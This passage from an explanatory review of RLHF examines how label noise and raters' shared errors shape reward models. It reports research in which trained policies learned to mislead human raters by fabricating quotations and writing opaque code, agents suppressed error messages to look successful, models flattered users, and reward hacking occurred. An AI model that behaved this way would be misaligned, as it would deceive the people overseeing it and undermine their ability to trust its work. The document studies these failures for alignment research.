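When a pair has only one label, the share of labels favoring either answer is 0 or 1, so the best-fitting reward margin between the two answers is infinite. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three answers, the first of which is truly the best. The dataset compares the first and second answers 1,000 times but the first and third only once. With probability 0.27, the single label favors the worse answer, and a model that fits the data fully will then rank the third answer first, with an infinite lead. In a neural network, different pairs share the same weights, which limits the effect. Stopping training early also helps, and Zhu and colleagues attribute the frequent decline of reward models after one pass through the data to this kind of overfitting.

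In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) found that heavily memorised comparisons were rare, and that memorisation occurred mostly on pairs where raters had expressed a strong preference. One might expect a reward model that sees the data repeatedly to memorise raters' guesses, since it has no other way to fit them. To measure memorisation, they trained the same model of about a billion parameters on 25 overlapping subsets of the data, so that each comparison was in the training set for 20 runs and absent for five. The model has memorised a comparison if it predicts the rater's choice much better when that comparison was in its training set.

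In one of Verhoeven and colleagues' two datasets, the training objective included the strength of the preference, which would push the model to fit strong preferences more closely. The objective for the other dataset had no such term, but they saw the same pattern there, using strengths they inferred from other people's ratings. They call this a misallocation, because they would rather a model memorised the difficult cases and generalised to the easy ones. For chance-level comparisons, though, the pattern is helpful, because a model that memorises few close calls will also memorise few of the raters' guesses.

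### Corrupting labels on purpose

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested the theory by reversing some labels at random in four public datasets and training reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on them. When more labels were reversed, the models' predicted probabilities clustered more closely around 0.5, as the formula implies. With 30% of labels reversed, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy.

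Guessing already scores 50%, so a reward model that starts at 70% accuracy and keeps 79% of that accuracy ends up at 55%, losing three quarters of its advantage over guessing. Shen and colleagues are therefore too generous when they describe performance as unaffected until 30–40% of labels are flipped.

Alongside the choice-blindness experiment, Wu ran a more detailed version of this test on Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 comparisons. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the average margin of DeBERTa (86 million parameters), and reversing 32.6% halved that of Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). Accuracy fell much more slowly. DeBERTa's dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 4.5 points with 30%, and 17.4 points with 50%, which brought it down to chance. Confident correct predictions disappeared, but confident wrong ones didn't become more common, so random labels made the model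 unsure, as the theory predicts, rather than teaching it the opposite of what raters wanted.

The Gemma figure is harder to reconcile with the formula. Small margins should shrink by the factor 1 − 2e and large ones by more, so reversing 25% of the labels should at least halve any margin, but the figure for Gemma is 32.6%. Wu suggests that larger models are more robust, which may be true, but the 32.6% comes from a curve fitted to five corruption levels, with none between 30% and 50%. The labels also contained errors before any were reversed. Wu estimates their error rate at 10–15%, based on Anthropic's 63% agreement figure. If researchers and crowdworkers made independent random errors at the same rate, that figure would imply about 25%.

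A reward model's predictions can change a lot even when its accuracy falls only slightly. With 10% of labels reversed, DeBERTa's predictions changed on 11.3% of test pairs, but its accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. About 6% of predictions must therefore have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes might appear between any two training runs, even on identical labels.

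Wu then used the corrupted models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The model trained with half its labels reversed did no better than picking at random, as judged by the model trained on the original labels. The corrupted model's own scores for the chosen responses still rose as the number of candidates grew, partly because the highest of 64 random numbers is usually higher than the highest of four. A developer who watched only those scores would think the responses were steadily improving.

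In one experiment, Wu reversed 30% of the labels, chosen by margin. Reversing the labels on the pairs with the largest margins left the signal mostly intact, but reversing those on the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. If the labels on the close pairs had been random, they would have been just as random after being reversed, and the model would have learned about as much as before. So those labels must have carried a good deal of information.

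*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) also suggests that low preference strength is poor evidence that a rater was guessing. Training on the 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength made a reward model worse, and reversing their labels made it better. Reversal would have changed nothing if those labels had been coin flips. This result and the previous one disagree about whether the labels were mostly right or mostly wrong, perhaps because low preference strength can mean either that a reward model is undecided or that it favors the response the human rejected.

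Other experiments replace labels instead of reversing them. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced some seven-point labels, which ranged from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", with a random point on the scale. A random point indicates the wrong winner three times in seven, so randomizing 50% of the labels reverses about 21% of them and produces some ties. The table shows the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter reward model on two standard benchmarks.

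| Share of random labels | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

When 75% of the labels were random, the remaining real labels were enough for the model to score 72% on RewardBench. With entirely random labels, the model learned essentially nothing, and five passes through the data barely improved its fit to the training labels. It could have memorised more, since the same method with clean labels predicted the exact point on the scale for 60% of training pairs but only 30% of new ones. This fits Verhoeven's finding that reward models memorise real preferences more readily than close calls.

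Afsharrad and colleagues also tried moving labels one step up or down the scale, and accuracy barely changed even when they moved every label. A one-step move can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. Raters therefore do far less harm when they misjudge the size of a preference than when they guess which response is better.

Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, reversed half the labels and found that a standard reward model collapsed to random performance. Their generative reward model, which writes out an evaluation before giving a score, dropped at first and then partly recovered. Labels that are half reversed contain no information about which response is better, so the recovery can't have come from them. Jian and colleagues say that the model kept its ranking ability from an earlier stage of training. A second generative model, trained to compare responses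 side by side, also collapsed.

The simulation in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) comes closest to a real mixture of easy and hard comparisons. For between 10% and 80% of the comparisons, it set each response's chance of being preferred to between 40% and 60%, and it left the rest unchanged. The model's choices on clean test data got worse as the share of these near-even comparisons grew. But each one replaced an informative comparison, so the simulation can't separate the harm done by guesses from the loss of good labels. The other corruption experiments have the same limitation.

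### Why noise might leave a taste for length

One result doesn't fit the theory. Wu reports that the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half the labels reversed. Wu concludes that a model trained on pure noise ranks responses by length.

The 0.16 is a Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves, and the 0.39 is a Spearman correlation, which uses only their rank order. The Pearson correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.29 when 30% of labels were reversed, then fell to 0.15 when 50% were. Wu attributes the fall to the scores being compressed towards zero, but shrinking every score by the same proportion doesn't change a Pearson correlation. A few outlying scores or a curved relationship could explain the fall better.

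The rise up to 30% makes sense because length is a simple feature that varies in almost every pair, so a model can estimate its effect even from noisy labels. Subtler features, such as whether an argument is circular, appear in fewer pairs, so it takes less noise to hide their effects. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that even with uncorrupted labels, reward models' most confident predictions follow length, including most of the confident wrong ones. Random noise may therefore make a model rely more on length even if no rater guessed in favor of long answers.

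That explanation fails at 50%, where the labels contain no preference for length. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin et al., 2020) showed that when an image-recognition network is trained on random labels, its weights line up with the directions in which the data vary most. If length is one of the main ways in which a language model's representations of responses differ, random labels could similarly make the reward model's scores vary with length. The effect might be tiny, but that is enough to determine the order of scores that are all close to zero.

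This could explain why the scores depend on length, but not why longer responses score higher. Random labels should be as likely to favor shorter responses as longer ones. If longer responses scored higher in every training run, something else would have to be the cause, perhaps the language model as it was before any preference training.

Results on RM-Bench also hint that training on random labels can produce a mild preference for elaborate answers. The better response is more elaborate in the benchmark's easy pairs and less elaborate in its hard pairs. After training on entirely random labels, Afsharrad's model scored 54% on the easy pairs and 37% on the hard ones. There was only one model per noise level, so this difference could be due to chance. If random labels do favor longer answers, developers who rescale reward scores before reinforcement learning would amplify that preference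 along with everything else in the scores.

### Margins on disputed pairs

Corruption experiments show what happens when labels are random by design. The margins that reward models give to pairs on which raters disagreed can show whether real disagreement has the same effect. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on every individual label in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and recorded the probability of winning that each model assigned to the response it scored higher.

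| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| No rater opposed the majority's choice | 66.9% | 71.8% |
| Raters disagreed | 66.3% | 67.8% |
| Most raters called a tie | 58.0% | 63.1% |

These figures can't fall below 50% because they always refer to the response the model favors, so ties are a fairer baseline. If raters chose at random on disputed pairs and the model could recognise this, the figures for those pairs should be similar to those for ties. In HelpSteer2 they fall about halfway between ties and agreed pairs, and in MultiPref they are almost the same as for agreed pairs. Where MultiPref raters had significant preferences in opposite directions, the figure was even higher, at 69.0%. Zhang and colleagues also tried to detect disputed pairs by their small margins, but did slightly worse than guessing.

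Part of the reason is that disputed pairs needn't be evenly split. If three raters out of four pick the same response, q is 0.75 and the margin should be 1.10. Also, a reward model doesn't fit each pair separately. If longer answers win 65% of all comparisons, the model can learn to give them a margin of about 0.62, and it will apply that margin even where raters were evenly divided over length. For the margin to shrink on such pairs, the model would have to predict which pairs divide raters.

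Contradictory labels therefore don't simply cancel in real data. But most of the disagreements in Zhang's data were about taste, so they don't show whether raters who miss an error are guessing. A developer could test that by training a reward model only on comparisons where raters' accuracy is known to be about 50%, then checking how well it predicts the same raters' choices on new comparisons of that kind. If the raters were guessing, the model would be right half the time. If it did clearly better, the raters would be responding to something other than correctness.

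## How shared errors teach persuasiveness

When raters who can't judge correctness all rely on the same cue, such as a confident tone, their errors don't cancel out the way random guesses would. Training can then produce a large reward for that cue, as a small example shows.

### A reward model with two features

Suppose a reward model can detect two features of a response: whether it is correct and whether it is assertive. Each comparison has one correct and one incorrect response, and one assertive and one hesitant response. The features are unrelated, so the correct response is the assertive one half the time. If w_C is the weight on correctness and w_A the weight on assertiveness, the margin in favor of the correct response is

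w_C + w_A when the correct response is assertive, and

w_C − w_A when it is hesitant.

On 70% of items, raters pick the correct response 90% of the time, whatever its tone. On the other 30% they can't judge correctness, and they pick the more assertive response 80% of the time. Their accuracy on these hard items is 50%. Over the whole dataset, they pick the correct response this often:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87 when it is assertive

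0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 when it is hesitant

The margins settle at the log-odds of these rates, ln(0.87/0.13) = 1.90 and ln(0.69/0.31) = 0.80. The weight on correctness is half their sum, 1.35, and the weight on assertiveness is half their difference, 0.55.

| Training data | Weight on correctness | Weight on assertiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items only | 2.20 | 0 |
| All items, if raters flip coins on the hard ones | 1.27 | 0 |
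| All items, if raters follow assertiveness on the hard ones | 1.35 | 0.55 |

Raters' random guesses and shared errors reduce the weight on correctness by about the same amount, but only shared errors create a reward for tone.

This reward model still scores every correct response above every incorrect one, because 1.35 is more than 0.55. A developer who tested it on pairs with gold labels would find no mistakes. The reward for tone changes the ranking only when both responses are right or both are wrong, and the model then gives the assertive one a 63% chance of being preferred. This situation is common in reinforcement learning, because a policy that can't solve a problem can still produce assertive answers.

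Developers can compensate for evenly spread guessing by weakening the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. That would backfire here, because restoring the effective weight on correctness from 1.35 to 2.20 would also raise the weight on assertiveness from 0.55 to 0.90.

A more capable reward model may distinguish hard items from easy ones, for example because the hard ones are proofs rather than recipes, and learn a separate rule for them. Its weights on easy items are 2.20 for correctness and 0 for assertiveness. On hard items they are 0 for correctness and ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for assertiveness. This model predicts the raters' choices more accurately but ranks responses to hard items less accurately. When the correct response to a hard item is the hesitant one, the model with a single rule scores it 0.80 higher than the incorrect response, because it applies what it learned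 from easy items to hard ones. The model with separate rules scores the incorrect response 1.39 higher.

The single rule helps only if the reward model can detect correctness on hard items when the raters can't. If it can detect correctness only on easy items, the best-fitting weights are about 2.39 for correctness and 0.70 for assertiveness, and its preferences on hard items depend only on assertiveness.

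### Assertive responses and missed errors

Real raters miss more errors in assertive text. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions, some to sound authoritative, some to sound cautious and some that didn't mention tone. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the three researchers carefully checked a subset. The table shows the share of responses with factual errors, excluding refusals.

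| Instructed tone | Crowdworkers' count | Researchers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

By the researchers' count, the authoritative responses had about twice as many errors as the cautious ones, but crowdworkers reported less than a third as many. Each of the researchers' percentages comes from only about 50 to 60 responses, so the difference they found could be due to chance. The crowdworkers' percentages are more reliable because each comes from a few hundred responses.

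These weren't chance-level comparisons, though. Crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so they could have found many of the errors they missed. At 60 pence per pair of responses, some presumably didn't bother when the text sounded confident. Raters who can't check facts probably rely on tone at least as much, but this experiment doesn't test that.

Raters' general impressions also affected how many errors they reported. When Hosking and colleagues paired a response with the wrong prompt, crowdworkers marked it as less factual, although its facts hadn't changed. So a rater who likes a response's tone may report fewer errors without having looked for any.

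Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. I would not read much into that figure alone, because the wording of the question explains part of it. Raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and people are likely to find a good response persuasive.

Raters seem to dislike hedging more than they like emphasis. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) counted expressions of certainty and uncertainty in the chosen and rejected responses of preference datasets. Raters chose plain statements slightly more often than emphatic ones, but they were biased against statements that expressed doubt. A policy trained on such labels would gain more by dropping "I think" than by adding "definitely". Dropping "I think" improves a correct answer but makes a wrong one more misleading.

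Reward models show the same pattern. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical responses and found that reward models consistently favored the copy with the higher score, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected the response. If an answer is wrong, a good reward model should at least prefer the version that admits doubt, but *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model it tested significantly preferred the direct version.

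### Agreeing with the user

Flattery and agreement are harder to assess than tone, because agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault. The best-known early evidence is from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data for 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They fitted a weight to each feature, much as in the two-feature example. The fitted model predicted raters' choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

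Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, but no single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. That corresponds to a weight of at most 0.24, less than half of the 0.55 in the example. Truthfulness also helped a response win. But GPT-4 labeled which responses were truthful, so if both GPT-4 and the rater mistook a falsehood for the truth, the rater's preference for it would be counted as a preference for truth.

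Sharma and colleagues also tested how difficulty affects raters' choices. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote responses that either corrected the user or convincingly agreed. Crowdworkers, who had no internet access, usually preferred corrections that came with an explanation, but did so less reliably on harder misconceptions. They were judging someone else's mistake and had no reason to feel flattered, so if they chose the wrong response, it was probably because they found it convincing.

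The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the sycophantic response higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still favored the sycophantic response 45% of the time. The test was deliberately severe, since the researchers had used another reward model to pick each sycophantic response from 4,096 candidates. They also defined the hardest misconceptions as the ones Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. Because 45% is close to chance, the reward model had mostly failed to distinguish true responses from false ones on these items, rather than learned to prefer the false ones.

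More recent work suggests that raters' preference for agreement is fairly weak. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how much responses in three human preference datasets validated the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters chose the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

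| | HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons with a claim | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is often strongest where agreement is appropriate, which weakens the claim that raters teach models to flatter. The Anthropic column in the table fits that conclusion well, but Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, fits it poorly because its largest figure is for invalid claims. Even appropriate agreement can cause problems, since a reward model may learn to favor agreement without learning when it is appropriate.

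In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when rater bias produces a reward for agreement. For a prompt in which the user states a false belief, they pair each response that agrees with the belief with each response that corrects it. They then take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing response in each pair. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the average of these log-odds is positive.

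The reward model can therefore favor correction even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose raters pick the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the falsehood is obvious. The average log-odds of agreement are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10 = −0.09, which slightly favors correction. Hard items lack those obvious cases. If raters can't see the error and pick the agreeing response 80% of the time in every pair, the average is +1.39, which favors agreement.

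Shapira and colleagues then used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question in a factual set. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They didn't examine the labels used to train those reward models, so the experiment can't show that raters were the cause. They also point out that a rater may favor a false answer because they already believe it. That is also a shared error, but it doesn't involve persuasion.

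### Cues that raters don't fall for

Reward models can also reward features that people dislike. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote responses to make them longer, more structured, heavier in jargon, more sycophantic or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. For jargon and vagueness, the rate was above 50%, which is worse than choosing at random.

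People preferred the padded response 34% of the time, and reward models preferred it 60% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 21% and 47.5%. Models used directly as judges had a different weakness, preferring the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. This is a problem for RLAIF because such judges supply its labels.

Padding and jargon are easy to spot when two responses differ in little else, but in ordinary training data they come mixed with other qualities. In the reward models' training data, responses with jargon won 54.4% of the time against responses without it, and responses with a list won 65.5% of the time against responses without one. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models exaggerate these small imbalances.

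A reward model can learn to favor assertive responses even if no rater makes a mistake. Suppose raters ignore tone and pick the correct response 90% of the time, but the assertive response happens to be correct in 60% of pairs. The assertive response then wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the time. A reward model that can't detect correctness will give assertiveness a weight of ln(0.58/0.42) = 0.32. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) call this a shortcut in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, meaning that the model relies on a feature that correlates with the label in training and becomes less accurate on new data where that correlation doesn't hold.

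A reward model's high scores for jargon are therefore poor evidence that jargon misled the raters. To show that it did, a developer needs the raters' own choices on items with gold labels.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

A policy can change what the rater sees, as well as the tone and flattery in its text. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses raters who judge an AI agent's work from incomplete evidence, such as a log file. These raters know their evidence is incomplete, so they form a belief about what probably happened and choose the response with the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats this expected value as the true value and trains the policy to maximise it.

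Two errors are possible. A rater overestimates when the apparent value is higher than the true value, and underestimates when it is lower. Lang and colleagues compare the policy that RLHF favors with the policy that is truly best, and define two kinds of failure:

- Deceptive inflation: average overestimation is higher than under the best policy, and so is the apparent value.
- Overjustification: average underestimation is lower than under the best policy, and so is the true value.

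Their example of deceptive inflation is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that the installation succeeds half the time, and that a success is worth 4 and a failure −2. With errors visible, the true and apparent values both average 1. Suppressing errors lowers the true value by 1 whether or not the installation succeeds, because later problems become harder to trace, so the true average falls to 0.

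But a hidden failure leaves nothing in the log. The rater thinks the agent probably never tried, which is worth 0, and sees only a 10% chance of a hidden failure, which is worth −3, so the failure appears to be worth −0.3. If successes still appear to be worth 4, suppression has an apparent value of 1.85, and RLHF selects it over honest logging. That would change only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure at two thirds or more.

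Overjustification can happen when the default log doesn't mention successes. Suppose a successful installation is worth 4 and a skipped one is worth 0, and a rater who sees a silent log thinks the two are equally likely. The rater then values the success at 2. A verbose log would prove that the installation worked, but the extra reading time lowers its value to 3. The rater also values it at 3, so RLHF trains the agent to write the verbose log, although the silent one is worth more. Padding a correct proof with routine algebra to reassure the rater would be a similar case.

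Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever the policy RLHF favors isn't truly the best and the best policy isn't one that RLHF favors. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. Moving from the best policy to the one RLHF favors raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so this difference grows. Overestimation must therefore rise, underestimation must fall, or both. The same reasoning applies to DPO, and it doesn't require the policy to intend to deceive anyone.

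The theory assumes unlimited comparisons and raters who weigh their beliefs rationally, and it treats those beliefs as fixed while the policy changes. Fixed beliefs cause much of the raters' error. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the policy behaved would be right about it on average, even if the log showed nothing. A real rater may still trust clean logs because an earlier model never hid errors.

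Knowing what raters believe helps, but it isn't always enough. Standard RLHF chose the wrong action in four simulated cases. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found the best action in three of them, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck. When an installation succeeds, it looks the same to raters whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so their choices can't reveal how bad they think suppression is.

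A rater who reads all of Proof B but can't recognise the circular step is in a similar position. She takes in a short argument with correct equations and bases her choice on that. She would give the same label to a valid proof that gave her the same impression.

### When raters don't teach persuasiveness

In the two-feature example, the weight on assertiveness is zero only if raters pick the correct response equally often when it is assertive and when it is hesitant. This might happen because raters ignore tone, or because those who like assertiveness balance those who dislike it. More generally, a cue gets no reward if it is unrelated to raters' choices once the model has accounted for the other features it can detect. A cue can therefore get rewarded as a shortcut when the model can't detect what raters were actually judging.

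Rewarding a cue is also harmless, and even useful, if the cue tracks correctness on hard items. If the assertive response to a hard item is correct 80% of the time, raters who pick it 80% of the time are right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. That is above chance, so the reward model learns something true from them. But the cue has to keep tracking correctness after training. If the policy learns to sound equally sure of everything, its tone no longer indicates correctness but still earns the same reward.

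The error rates from Hosking and colleagues give some idea of which cues might qualify. Responses written to sound authoritative had more factual errors than cautious ones, so assertiveness was a bad guide to accuracy when models were told to adopt it. Responses written in complex language had fewer errors than those in simple language, 18.6% compared with 25.0%, although about 60 responses of each kind are too few to confirm the difference. In both cases, the models were following instructions about style. A model choosing its own tone might sound more confident when it has better reason to be, at least until training rewards it for sounding confident.

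## Does RLHF teach models to mislead raters?

If a reward model rewards whatever convinces raters, a policy trained on it should win more approval without being right more often, and raters should accept more of its wrong answers. Testing this requires gold labels and human judgments of the policy's answers from before and after training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test, which found this pattern. Researchers connected with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, later corrected part of the setup and got nearly the opposite result.

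### Two tasks and three rewards

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words. Wen and colleagues reduced the answer options from four to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The policy picked an option and wrote an argument for it. The answers counted as correct came from groups of three to five readers with no time limit.

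The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems. The policy wrote a Python program for each problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

The researchers trained policies on three different rewards:

- For QuALITY, a general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users.
- Also for QuALITY, a task-specific reward model learned from 8,525 human judgments of single answers and their arguments.
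- For APPS, a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests, and 0 otherwise.

The APPS reward used no human labels because no large enough dataset existed. Instead, it imitated what raters do. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one rater and another and higher than the 0.49 between raters and the gold label.

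The policies had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. For QuALITY, the team hired 45 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork and kept 35, dropping those who did badly in training or agreed blindly with the model. These raters could read the passage but had only three minutes per question, enough to cover about a fifth of it at an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. For APPS, ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

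Raters judged answers to 250 questions per setup without knowing whether the model gave an answer before or after training. They rated their confidence that each answer was correct on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. Only ratings above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" counted as rejection.

### More approval, and more of it for wrong answers

Approval rose in all three setups, but correctness hardly improved in any. The false positive rate in the last row is the share of wrong answers that raters approved, measured on questions the policy got wrong both before and after training.

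| | QuALITY, general reward | QuALITY, task-specific reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Rater error | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

For the general reward model, Wen and colleagues also give the change in correctness, a fall of 1.8 points. That is enough to work out where the extra approval went. Approved wrong answers count towards both approval and error, and every right answer counts once, as either an approval or an error. So

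approval + error = correctness + 2 × (approved wrong answers)

with everything measured as a share of all answers. The changes in approval and error add up to 9.4 + 7.4 = 16.8 points. Approved wrong answers must therefore have risen by (16.8 + 1.8)/2 = 9.3 points, which leaves 0.1 points for right answers. Practically all of the new approval went to answers that were wrong.

The task-specific reward harmed raters' judgement more. If correctness stayed level there, approved wrong answers rose by 10.8 points and approved right answers fell by 4.8 points, so raters got worse at recognising both.

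On QuALITY, where raters chose between two options, their accuracy was already close to chance before RLHF, at 57% to 59%. It fell to 52% after training on the general reward and to 41.5% after training on the task-specific one. An error that many raters share can explain accuracy reliably below 50%, but guessing can't. With 250 equally weighted judgments, the standard error would be about 3 points, and the team's reweighting of the sample probably makes it larger, so it is likely but not certain that true accuracy under the task-specific reward was below 50%. On APPS, accuracy fell from 69%, well above chance, to 54%.

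Laziness doesn't seem to explain the raters' lower accuracy. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY in both conditions, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, 558 seconds against 540. Depending on the setup, between 71% and 90% of raters individually became less accurate, so the result wasn't driven by a few gullible people. The APPS figure rests on only ten people, though, and its p-value is 0.049.

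The most useful control replaced the flawed rewards with the gold label. Correctness then rose, approval rose only slightly or even fell, and the false positive rate went up much less. So how much reinforcement learning makes wrong answers more convincing depends on what the reward measures.

### How the wrong answers got past people

Before training, the policy often undermined its own wrong answers. In one argument, it began by defending option A and finished by defending option B. After training, it stuck to one side in its arguments and gave evidence that looked relevant. On a question about open-access publishing, the trained policy made up a quotation full of figures about billions of dollars added to national economies. The rater agreed, writing that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

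For programs, training mostly affected readability. Wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow after training, so raters gave up on reading them and relied on tests. In one example, the untrained policy wrote a tidy program that passed 58.3% of the APPS tests but failed the first test the rater wrote. The trained policy's program passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests but all of the rater's. The trained policy also avoided errors that raters tended to look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

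Wen and colleagues called this U-Sophistry (the U stands for "unintended") and stressed that it arose in a standard pipeline, with no prompt or reward designed to produce deception. That claim set the paper apart, but it later came into question.

### What the policy and the reward model could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ran the experiment's code, intending to build on it. With the general reward model, they reproduced the simulated part of the QuALITY result, in which reward rose and true accuracy fell slightly. But the trained policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that the original team released already answered B to 88.5% of questions.

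The code cut each passage to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues showed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one was still enough to answer the question. GPT-4o's answer was no in 86% to 88% of cases. A policy that answered the remaining 13% correctly and guessed on the rest would be right 0.13 + 0.87 × 0.5 = 56.5% of the time. The original policy started at about 52%, so unless the wording of the options hinted at the answer, it could improve by only about 4 points. That makes it much less surprising that correctness barely improved.

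The reward models had even less information, because their input included the question, the two options and the policy's argument but not the passage. Without the passage, they could not distinguish a real quotation from an invented one in the same style, so the reward could depend only on how plausible the argument sounded.

Chandna and colleagues complain that the paper doesn't mention any of this. An appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, and the policy did get part of it. A reader could hardly have told from the appendix what the reward model received.

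They then repaired the setup by giving both the policy and the reward model the full passage, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), and having the policy reason before answering rather than afterwards. True accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. In the original setup, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

### What the failed replication leaves open

To see how much the missing text mattered, Chandna and colleagues made the same cuts again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy dropped to not much better than guessing, but the original pattern of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without doing the task better, didn't return.

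This is a problem for their conclusion that the reward hacking was entirely due to the missing information. If it was, it should have returned when they removed the information again, but it didn't. The new model or the new prompts must have been enough to prevent it, and they didn't test those separately.

Their definition of reward hacking is also narrow, because it requires reward to go up and accuracy to go down. In the original experiment, accuracy went down by about 2 points, which is well within sampling error for 250 questions. A policy whose reward climbs while its accuracy stays near 50% wouldn't meet the definition but could be just as misleading. The original paper tested whether approval grows out of proportion to correctness, and only human raters can settle that.

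Chandna and colleagues didn't recruit any human raters. They reran only one of the original study's three setups, partly because each run took eight high-end processors about three days. Besides restoring the text, they wrote new prompts that instructed the reward model to judge whether the answer was correct and described a check that marks whether each quotation matches the passage. The check is a good idea, but it directly targets the invented evidence that fooled people in the original study, so it may account for some of the improvement.

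The programming result is more credible. The APPS code also truncated the problem description in about a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might encourage dense code that is hard to read. Chandna and colleagues, who didn't rerun the training, think this could explain part of the effect but would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of it.

### The reply, and what survives

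According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers regard the reward model's flaws as intrinsic to the design. The researchers argue that a reward model without the article is a fair stand-in for a person with a few minutes, who can't check a long article either. They add that common training software truncates long inputs and that many companies can't afford to do otherwise. They still call the result unintended because they never asked for deception or rewarded it directly.

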